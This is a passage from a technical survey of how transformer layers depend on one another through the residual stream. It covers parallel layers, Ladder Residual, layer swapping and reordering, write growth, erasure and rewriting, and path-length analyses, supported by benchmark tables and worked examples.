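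These benchmark runs withheld slightly less than the formula above, because Calvo González and colleagues let both feed-forward sublayers in a pair read the attention outputs of both layers to use the hardware efficiently. Zou and colleagues tested a similar change in LLaMA-7B with layers run in groups of four. Passing attention outputs to the feed-forward sublayers of later layers in the group raised the average score over ten tasks from 60.9 to 61.5, compared with 65.0 for the original model. Most of the drop in score in that experiment therefore came from inputs that the layers still did not receive.

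Larger models can also run many layers in parallel. In LLaMA-33B, which has 60 layers, Zou and colleagues ran 24 pairs of layers in parallel, and the average score fell from 71.7 to 69.2. The MMLU score again fell more, from 58.2 to 50.5.

Fine-tuning can recover part of the lost accuracy. Calvo González and colleagues trained only the paired layers in the version of Llama 3.2 3B with six parallel pairs. After 8,192 small training steps, MMLU accuracy had risen from 46.9% to 53.0%, or from 84% to 94% of the original score. Further training brought no improvement, so the layers adapted quickly but only partly to the missing inputs.

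### Why the loss can be small

When layer $i$'s output is small, withholding it removes approximately $J_j\, g_i(x)$, the first-order estimate of the connected component given earlier, from layer $j$'s output. The removed part can be large compared with layer $j$'s output and still be small compared with the whole residual stream.

Suppose the stream has length 100 and each layer writes a vector of length 5. In Pythia-6.9B, the connected component of two neighbouring layers is on average 54% as long as the second layer's write, or 2.7 in this example. Running the layers in parallel then changes layer $j$'s write by more than half its length, but the stream by less than 3%. If the missing vector is perpendicular to the stream, the direction of the next layer's input changes by only about 1.5 degrees.

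The share measures how much of a layer's input, or of its response, comes from its predecessor, while necessity concerns how the model's predictions change when that input is missing. Layer $j$ may therefore depend heavily on layer $i$ even though the model as a whole depends only slightly on the connection between them.

Zou and colleagues give a related explanation. They found that neighbouring layers in LLaMA models have very similar inputs, especially at greater depth and in larger models, because each layer's output is small compared with the sum of all earlier outputs. But similar inputs do not guarantee similar outputs, because a layer may read precisely the directions in which the two inputs differ, as we would expect if dependencies are local.

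The argument also has limits at both ends of the model. The first layer's output is not small compared with the embedding it is added to, so the approximation may fail there. No layer follows the last one to correct an error. In the other layers, too, length alone is not a reliable guide, as Kim and Lim's comparison with random vectors showed.

### Comparing the reported costs

The identity between parallel execution and deletion makes it possible to compare the two sets of perplexity results. At first sight they disagree.

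| Model | Pairs changed at once | Test text | Original perplexity | Factor by which perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13 | RedPajama | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Amber-7B | 1 | WikiText-103 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | WikiText-103 | 19.3 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | WikiText-103 | 24.4 | 218 |

If each of the 13 pairs in Llama 2 7B raised perplexity by the same factor, that factor would be 1.03. A single pair in Pythia-6.9B seems to raise perplexity far more than all 13 pairs in Llama 2 7B combined.

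The figures probably differ partly because they include different pairs of layers. Calvo González and colleagues left the first and last few layers unchanged, whereas Kim and Lim's windows run through the whole depth of each model. Kim and Lim also do not say how they combined the windows into one factor, and a single bad pair can dominate a plain average. In a model with 31 adjacent pairs, 30 factors of 1.1 and one of 172 average 6.6.

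Their results for removing layers make this more plausible. In Pythia-6.9B, removing two neighbouring layers near the end raised perplexity from 19.3 to 32.4, a factor of 1.7, while removing two near the start raised it to 178.5, a factor of 9.2. Running the late pair in parallel would keep both layers and withhold only the first one's output from the second, so it is unlikely to raise perplexity by a factor of 6.6.

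The models and texts differ as well. RedPajama imitates the training data of the first LLaMA models, so it resembles text that a Llama model was trained on. OLMo-1B has only 16 layers, and each may do a larger share of the computation than a layer in a 32-layer model. The closest check is Zou and colleagues' experiment on LLaMA-7B, which also changed one pair at a time and showed little harm in the middle layers. Running both experiments on the same model and text, with a separate result for each pair, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

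### Outputs that arrive one sublayer late

Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Ladder-Residual*, withheld outputs throughout a model instead of in separate pairs. Let $r_i$ be the stream after sublayer $i$, and let $s_{i+1}$ be the function that the next sublayer computes. The standard update and the Ladder Residual update are

$$r_{i+1} = r_i + s_{i+1}(r_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i + s_{i+1}(r_{i-1})$$

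Each sublayer reads the residual stream without the output of the sublayer just before it. That output still enters the stream, where the sublayer after next can read it. The purpose is to save time when several processors share the work of each sublayer, since the next sublayer can start while the processors are still combining their results from the previous one.

The design withholds from each sublayer only the output of the sublayer directly before it, which is less than a whole layer. An attention sublayer doesn't receive the previous layer's feed-forward output but can read that layer's attention output. A feed-forward sublayer doesn't receive its own layer's attention output but can read everything from the previous layer. This still halves the longest possible chain of steps, from 64 sublayers to 32 in a 32-layer model.

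Zhang and colleagues trained models of two sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They compared Ladder Residual with the standard design and with a common alternative in which the attention and feed-forward sublayers of each layer read the same input.

| Parameters | Design | Average score on six benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikitext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | Standard | 59.98 | 18.54 |
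| 1.2 billion | Parallel sublayers | 58.75 | 18.95 |
| 1.2 billion | Ladder Residual | 58.92 | 18.42 |
| 3.5 billion | Standard | 64.11 | 14.48 |
| 3.5 billion | Parallel sublayers | 63.03 | 14.96 |
| 3.5 billion | Ladder Residual | 62.91 | 14.90 |

At the smaller size, Ladder Residual had slightly lower perplexity than the standard model and a slightly lower benchmark score. At the larger size, it was a little worse on both. Access to the preceding sublayer's output is therefore useful, but a model that never has it can learn to predict text almost as well.

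Later work on mixture-of-experts models found similarly small differences. Zarka, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model with 2.5 billion parameters in both designs, and the validation loss was 2.345 for the standard design and 2.358 for the ladder design. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) compares a standard model with one whose sublayers read a partly updated stream, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The standard model's average benchmark score was 50.33, and the other model's was 50.38.

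Zhang and colleagues examined how much the sublayers of an existing model have come to rely on their neighbours, which training from scratch does not show. They converted the upper 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without changing any weights, tested the model, and then retrained it with two passes over an instruction dataset of 3 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Original | Converted | Converted and retrained |
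|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.1 | 63.2 | 67.3 |
| HellaSwag (text continuation) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 60.4 | 30.5 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 85.0 | 10.5 | 86.8 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 56.1 | 41.7 | 57.6 |

The original weights depended on the previous layer's output, especially for programming and maths. Modest retraining removed that dependence in the upper half of the model. When Zhang and colleagues converted the upper 20 layers instead, the average after retraining was only 53.9. They also found that changing lower layers destroyed knowledge that was hard to restore without large-scale retraining.

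The retrained model's higher average may come from the retraining data rather than the new design, because the comparison lacks a standard Llama trained on the same data. Zarka and colleagues included such a control when they converted the upper half of their 2.5-billion-parameter model to a variant of the ladder design that also chooses the experts from an older version of the stream.

Conversion raised the loss from 2.345 to 2.416. Further training on about a tenth of the original number of tokens lowered it to 2.352, while the same amount of further training lowered the unconverted model's loss to 2.319. The gap between the two models therefore shrank by only about half, from 0.071 to 0.033.

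### Swapping and reordering layers

Swapping two neighbours also prevents the second from reading the first, but it adds a connection that did not exist before, because the first now reads the second. To first order, the swapped result differs from the normal one by

$$J_i\, g_j(x) - J_j\, g_i(x)$$

The two terms can cancel. In the single-number example, 8 becomes 18 in either order, even though what each layer writes depends on whether the other has acted first. So if swapping two layers changes the result little, their order matters little, but one layer may still need the other's output.

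*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested the effects of deleting each layer and swapping each pair of adjacent layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deletion, which is consistent with both layers still contributing after a swap.

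Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every case. Lad and colleagues argue that this layer acts as an extension of the embedding. Without it, the rest of the model receives a kind of input it was not trained on. Swapping the last two layers was equally damaging in Pythia but left the predictions of GPT-2 models largely unchanged. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and may encourage redundancy, but the study did not isolate the cause of the difference.

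Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged longer stretches of layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B. Apart from the first and last few layers, the model was fairly robust to skipping a layer or swapping two adjacent ones. Its performance also declined only gradually as they reversed or shuffled more of the middle layers. Both rearrangements did less harm than skipping the same layers, so layers can still contribute when their input doesn't come from the layer that normally precedes them. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most harm, so the model's tolerance of reordering can't be explained by the middle layers all doing the same thing.

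Sun and colleagues also ran middle layers in parallel and were surprised that this did more harm than reversing them. The likely reason is that they averaged the layers' outputs instead of adding up what each layer wrote:

$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l} g_l(x)$$

With ten layers, each write enters the stream at a tenth of its normal strength, so the experiment combines withholding with something close to skipping the layers. The weaker writes would also explain why performance improved when the result was fed back through the same layers several times, and why the best number of repetitions rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Ten repetitions restore the writes to about full strength. They also let the layers read each other's earlier outputs, which may account for part of the gain.

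Robustness to reordering varies between model families. The preprint *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B behaves much like Llama 2 7B, while Pythia-6.9B is less robust, especially to changes in order. This could partly explain why perplexity rises by different amounts in Pythia and Llama.

### Mathematical tasks

Middle layers can usually work without the previous layer's output, but maths problems are the main exception. When Sun and colleagues ran middle layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where it fell sharply. In an example from the preprint, a model with a few parallel layers was asked to calculate the cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right multiplications but calculated three times 42 as 142.

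Sun and colleagues suggest that the order of the layers matters more for reasoning than for tasks that mostly require knowing what fits a context. A layer can add two numbers only if an earlier layer has identified them, whereas several layers can each raise the score of a plausible next word independently.

The format of the tests may exaggerate the difference. A GSM8K solution requires the model to write many tokens in a row, and one wrong digit can make the answer wrong. If a change leaves each of 100 tokens right with a probability of 98%, the whole solution is right only 13% of the time. HellaSwag requires only a single choice. But format cannot be the whole explanation, because ARC and MMLU are also multiple-choice tests. ARC scores declined steeply in most of Sun and colleagues' experiments, and MMLU scores fell much faster than HellaSwag scores when Calvo González and colleagues added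 pairs.

The Ladder Residual results show that even maths does not require every sublayer to read the output of the one just before it. Retraining raised the converted Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 10.5% to 86.8%, slightly above the original model's, even though sublayers in the upper 16 layers still received the previous sublayer's output late. With 20 layers converted, the same retraining reached only 76.2%. The model could adapt its calculation to the missing inputs in the upper half, but it adapted less well when the change extended further down.

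## Why recent layers weigh more: growth, erasure and rewriting

A pre-norm transformer gives every earlier write the same coefficient, but Knittel and Pfister's map and several designs with learned weights still favour recent writes. Three mechanisms could be responsible. Later layers may write longer vectors (growth), cancel what earlier layers wrote (erasure), or read old information and write it again in another form, so that it reaches the target as a recent write (rewriting).

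A dependency map that leaves out the size of each write would help separate these mechanisms. For direct effects, this means dividing a source's effect on the target by the length of the source's write. For Knittel and Pfister's score, it means using the cosine between the neuron's weights and the source's output vector, ignoring how much the source's activation varies. If growth is the only cause, the bright band next to the diagonal should disappear from such a map.

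### How growth changes each layer's share

Suppose that all writes are perpendicular and that each is $r$ times as long as the one before. The squared length of their sum is then the sum of their squared lengths, and the last $k$ of $n$ writes hold the share

$$\frac{\sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} r^{2i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^{2i}} = \frac{1-r^{-2k}}{1-r^{-2n}}$$

With $r = 1$ the share is $k/n$, the equal-share baseline. Squared length is the right quantity for Knittel and Pfister's score because it squares a dot product. If a neuron's weights have no particular relation to any source, the expected squared dot product is proportional to the squared length of what the source writes.

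In GPT-2 XL, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the model's depth. If writes keep the same size relative to the stream, they grow at the same rate. The table applies the formula to 40 writes.

| Length of each write | Share of the last write | Share of the last five | Share of the first twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 2.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 4.5% longer than the one before | 8.7% | 37% | 15% |
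| 10% longer than the one before | 17% | 61% | 2% |

Growth of 4.5% per layer could produce a visible band on a map like Knittel and Pfister's. Suppose a target has ten earlier layers, and the dot products between its weights and the sources follow a normal distribution whose spread grows by 4.5% per layer. Keeping the top 15% of all components would then keep about 23% of those in the nearest layer and 8% of those in the most distant, even though no neuron in this example is biased toward recent layers.

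Growth depends only on the source layer, so an ordinary map can test whether it explains why recent layers weigh more. If length grows 4.5% per layer, layer 10 has about 19% more squared length than layer 8. If growth is the whole explanation, layer 10 should outweigh layer 8 by the same 19% for every later target, near or far.

### A growing stream without growing writes

The stream can grow even if the writes do not. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) consider $L$ unrelated writes of length 1. Their sum has an expected squared length of $L$, so the stream's length grows as $\sqrt{L}$. After 40 writes, the stream is 6.3 times as long as any one of them, and each write accounts for 2.5% of the expected squared length. Recent layers therefore lose most of their advantage when the stream grows as the square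 root of depth.

Franke and colleagues also point out that a layer would need to write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite what is already in the stream. Later layers would therefore need to write longer vectors to overwrite it, but they might not do so.

A late write can be small compared with the stream and still be the longest write in it. In the example with 4.5% growth, the last write is 29% as long as the stream. Reports that late layers contribute little relative to the stream therefore do not rule out that writes get longer with depth. The change in this ratio with depth is more informative, because the ratio stays roughly constant when writes grow in proportion to the stream and falls as $1/\sqrt{l}$ when writes are perpendicular and equal in length.

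Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report the average ratio for six models in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. The last two columns below are calculated for perpendicular writes, ignoring the embedding.

| Model | Layers | Measured ratio of write to stream | Expected if writes have equal length | Expected if each write is 4.5% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
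| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

The two shallow models and Llama 3.1 8B are closer to the figures for growing writes. The other three are closer to those for equal writes, and Qwen3.5-27B is below both. We therefore can't safely assume that writes in newer, deeper models grow at the same rate as in GPT-2 XL.

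The comparison is rough because the average over layers does not show how the ratio changes with depth. Writes that point partly along the stream also lengthen it faster than perpendicular ones, which lowers the ratio even if the writes grow. Gahtan and colleagues found that neighbouring writes are clearly related, with CKA similarity between 0.60 and 0.85, although writes can score highly on CKA without being parallel.

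If writes overlap in direction, each write's share of the sum is less clear. Two writes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 have a sum with a squared length of 3.6. Each write contributes 1 by itself, and the remaining 1.6 comes from the overlap and belongs to neither in particular.

### Which models show growth

How fast the residual stream grows with depth seems to depend on training and on where a model normalises. *Peri-LN* tracks the stream's variance, which is proportional to its squared length, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the pre-norm version, variance increased linearly with depth before training and exponentially after it. Normalising each sublayer's output as well as its input kept the increase moderate. If every normalised output adds the same variance, the stream's variance grows linearly with depth and its length grows with the square root of depth.

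However, *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the variance grew more with output normalisation than without it in models with 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A likely reason is that output normalisation includes a learned scale. Figliolia and Millidge note that such scales are usually exempt from weight decay, the penalty on large weights, so later layers can use them to write longer vectors. Normalised outputs are therefore equal in size only if the scales remain equal after training.

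Weight decay works against growth in layer outputs in standard pre-norm models. Each layer receives a normalised input, so it can write a longer vector only by having larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Figliolia and Millidge argue that later writes therefore fail to grow in proportion to the stream. Normalisation also removes the stream's length at each token from the layer's input, so the layer can match that length only on average. Franke and colleagues suggest that models partly avoid the penalty through the learned scale of the input normalisation, and suspect that this produces the large outputs in deep layers.

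Csordás and colleagues found evidence of both tendencies in Llama 3.1 70B. In the first half of the model, the ratio of write to stream stays fairly steady, as it would if writes grew along with the stream. The ratio drops around the middle, so a layer in the second half does not necessarily write a longer vector than its predecessors. The growth explanation is therefore more plausible for targets in the first half of this model.

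A single growth figure for a whole model can be misleading. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average length of the stream in Llama 3.2 1B rises from 9.26 to 941.86, roughly a hundredfold. It assigns the last value to layer 31, although the model has only 16 layers. If the numbering counts sublayers, the growth is about 35% per layer. But a few tokens can dominate such an average. Gahtan and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, the stream's length at the first token jumps 310-fold in an early layer.

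Neither of the two main kinds of dependency map removes the effect of the source's size. Knittel and Pfister's score includes it, and Csordás and colleagues divide by the length of the target's write, not the source's. The alignment-only ranking of neurons does not remove it either. The closest evidence on whether recent layers weigh more regardless of size comes from Attention Residuals, where sublayers give most weight to the latest output even though the model normalises all outputs before scoring them. Growth cannot directly explain that pattern, but this is a different architecture, and its weights could adapt to the design during training.

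### Erasing an earlier write

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in a four-layer model whose stream has 512 dimensions. They measured how much of an earlier write $b$ remains in a later state $a$ of the stream:

$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{\langle a, b \rangle}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if none of it is left. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote, stayed near 1 through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer consistently wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output in the median case.

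Janiak and colleagues checked that these heads were responding to the earlier write by subtracting it from the input that determines what the heads copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the later heads had been reading the first head's output and cancelling it, not just writing a fixed vector that happened to point the other way.

Erasure would remove old writes from the stream and leave recent ones, but it does not reduce an old write's direct effect, so it does not explain why direct effects are local. In the single-number example from the first section, layer 1 had the same direct effect on layer 3 even when layer 2 cancelled everything in the stream.

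Knittel and Pfister's method would treat both the original write and the one that cancels it as important sources. Suppose a later layer removes 90% of an early write. If the early activation has a variance of 1 and the neuron's weights align fully with both writes, the early write scores 1 and the later one scores 0.81, although their combined effect on the neuron has a variance of only 0.01. Erasure adds a strong recent source to the map without removing the old one. This makes the map somewhat more local, but not because the target has stopped reading distant layers.

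Direct attribution to the model's output can go wrong in the same way. Janiak and colleagues calculated how much the first head, and the heads that erase its output, contributed to the model's choice between its two top tokens. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70. In one prompt, the model had to complete a sentence about the top or bottom of a cupboard. The first head seemed to favour "bottom", but its apparent contribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so it did not depend on the prompt.

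In the single-number example, cancellation reduced the total effect to zero. Erasure should therefore make total effects more local than direct effects, unless another layer uses the information before it is erased. Total effects should also drop at the layer that erases the write, rather than gradually with distance.

It is uncertain how common this is in large models. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each write with the direction of the residual stream it is added to. The cosine similarity was briefly positive near the start, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, which suggests erasure. It turned positive around the middle. Yet skipping first-half layers has large effects throughout the rest of the model, so the information they write must either survive or influence other layers before it disappears.

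A negative cosine also does not show which earlier write a layer is removing. A layer that cancels one thing while adding another can have a cosine near zero. Exact cancellation is difficult because the layer reads a normalised stream and so has no access to the true length of what it must remove.

A direct-effect map would still show erasure after dividing by write size, because a write that cancels most of another must be almost as large as the original, so both would still appear as sources. Janiak and colleagues measure how long a write persists using the projection ratio, which already adjusts for the size of the earlier write. However, they report this for a single head in a small model, and the ratio measures the write's presence in the stream, not its use by a target.

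### How long an inserted direction survives

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested persistence more generally by inserting vectors into a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 type. The inserted vector $w$ was a tenth as long as the typical stream at that depth, and the experiment added it at 10% of the positions. If $\Delta$ is the resulting change in the stream after the last layer, then

$$\text{survival} = \cos(\Delta, w)$$

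Oskin numbers the layers from 0 to 11. Survival was 0.11 for vectors inserted before layer 2 and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those inserted before layer 11, depending on the kind of vector. Random directions survived best at every depth. Survival was generally worst for the directions in which the stream varies most.

Growth alone cannot explain the low survival of early vectors. The measure subtracts the stream of a normal run from the stream of the run with the inserted vector. If the vector did not change the outputs of later layers, the difference would equal the vector and survival would be 1, however much the stream had grown. Survival is lower than that, so the vector must have changed those outputs.

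Low survival does not mean that they erased it, though. Two invented cases with an inserted vector of length 1 give the same result:

| What later layers do | Left along the inserted direction | Added in perpendicular directions | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing, but write a large response | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Remove 90% and write a small response | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The measurement therefore mixes erasure with rewriting. A further experiment followed vectors inserted before layer 3. The cosine between the inserted vector and the resulting change in the stream was 0.89 one layer later, 0.70 after three layers and 0.25 after nine. After nine layers, the part of the change perpendicular to the inserted vector is almost four times as long as the part along it. Oskin concludes that by then, almost all of the change a layer receives is the model's response to the insertion.

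Early changes also spread to other tokens. When vectors were inserted before layer 0, the change at positions without an insertion was 40% as large as at positions with one, compared with 4% when they were inserted before layer 11. Only attention can carry a change to another position, so attention layers must have read this information and written it again at the other positions.

These results apply to artificial vectors, and a model's own writes may behave differently. The vectors that resemble the model's normal activity changed more than random ones, so survival could be lower for real writes.

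### Old information in a recent write

A three-layer chain shows how rewriting makes direct effects look local. Layer 1 writes a vector of length 1 in direction $p$. Layer 2 reads how much of $p$ is present and writes the same amount in a perpendicular direction $q$. Layer 3 weights $q$ by 1 and $p$ by 0.2, so without normalisation its output is 1.2.

| Intervention | Output of layer 3 | Relative change |
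|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | – |
| Remove layer 1's write from layer 3's input only | 1.0 | 17% |
| Remove layer 2's write from layer 3's input only | 0.2 | 83% |
| Skip layer 1 and let layer 2 recompute | 0 | 100% |
| Skip layer 2 | 0.2 | 83% |

Layer 3 depends mainly on its neighbour, layer 2, by direct effect, but even more on layer 1 by total effect, since all the information came from layer 1. In the expanded sum, the term for the route through both earlier layers, $W_3 W_2 W_1 x_0$, is large, and the term for the direct route from layer 1, $W_3 W_1 x_0$, is small.

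$p$ and $q$ are different directions, unlike the repeated features in attribution graphs, so layer 2 has done more than strengthen an existing write. It may have combined the information with something else or put it into a form that layer 3 can use.

Both writes have length 1, so dividing by write size leaves the direct effect just as local as before. A direct-effect map that remained local after this adjustment would be evidence for rewriting over growth. If rewriting is the cause, a total-effect map of the same model should be less local. Llama 3.1 70B partly fits this prediction, because its early layers have large total effects on distant ones. But the maps by Csordás and colleagues do not adjust for the size of the source, and total effects are biased towards distant sources anyway.

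Some evidence suggests that much of what layers write is a transformed version of the existing stream. For each layer of the 12-layer model, Oskin fitted one fixed matrix that predicts the layer's write from the stream entering it. The prediction accounted for 74% of the write's length, or about 55% of its squared length, on positions not used for fitting. Replacing a single layer's whole output with this prediction left the model's chosen token unchanged in a median of 92% of cases.

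A fixed matrix transforms every part of a sum in the same way. To the extent that a layer acts like a fixed matrix, its write contains a transformed copy of every earlier write. A target that reads only the latest write would therefore still receive information from the whole model below it.

The 74% may overstate how much information layers rewrite, because the matrix can use a nearly constant part of the stream to predict a nearly constant part of the write. The matrix also does not explain how the model responds to an inserted vector. Three layers after insertion, the change was closer to the original vector (a cosine of 0.70) than to the vector the fitted rotations predicted (0.60). The response therefore depends mostly on what is in the stream, rather than on a uniform rotation.

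### What path lengths say about distance

The idea of tracing separate paths through a residual network goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks whose modules have skip connections around them. A signal can pass through each module or around it, so a network with $n$ modules has $2^n$ paths from input to output.

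Veit and colleagues' main example had 110 layers in 54 modules. If every path counts once, the average path passes through 27 modules, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35. To find out how much paths of each length contribute to learning, they chose random sets of modules, sent the gradient backwards through only those modules, and let it bypass the rest. The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with the number of modules it passed through. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found that most of the gradient came from paths through about 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers.

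Deleting almost any one module from the residual network had no noticeable effect on accuracy, whereas deleting any layer from a network without skip connections reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting or shuffling several modules raised the error gradually.

Path length here is the number of modules a signal passes through, not the distance between them, so the importance of short paths is not evidence for locality. A path of length two could use the first and last modules or the last two. If a path passes through 10 of 54 modules chosen at random, consecutive modules on it are five apart on average. A path that moves only between neighbours from input to output must pass through all 54 modules, and paths of that length contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so if anything the result suggests that long skips matter.

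The expansion into paths carries over to transformers because they have the same kind of sum. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, applied it to attention, counting each head as a separate way through a layer. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, there are

$$\binom{L}{l} H^l$$

paths that pass through exactly $l$ heads. This shifts the count towards long paths. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the average path passes through about 11 layers.

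The number of paths is again a poor guide to their importance. Dong and colleagues proved that, under certain bounds on the weights, attention layers without skip connections or feed-forward sublayers quickly make the vectors at all positions identical as depth increases. They infer that a network with skip connections relies heavily on short paths to keep tokens distinct. Feed-forward sublayers slow the collapse, so the result does not establish how long the important paths are in a complete transformer.

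The exponential fall in the gradient was measured in image networks. In a language model, the gradient may fall at a different rate, or not exponentially at all. The paths also don't act independently in either kind of network, because a nonlinear layer responds to the sum of everything it receives and an attention head takes part in many paths at once. To study locality this way, researchers would have to group the paths in a trained transformer by the distances between the layers they visit, as well as by the number of layers.
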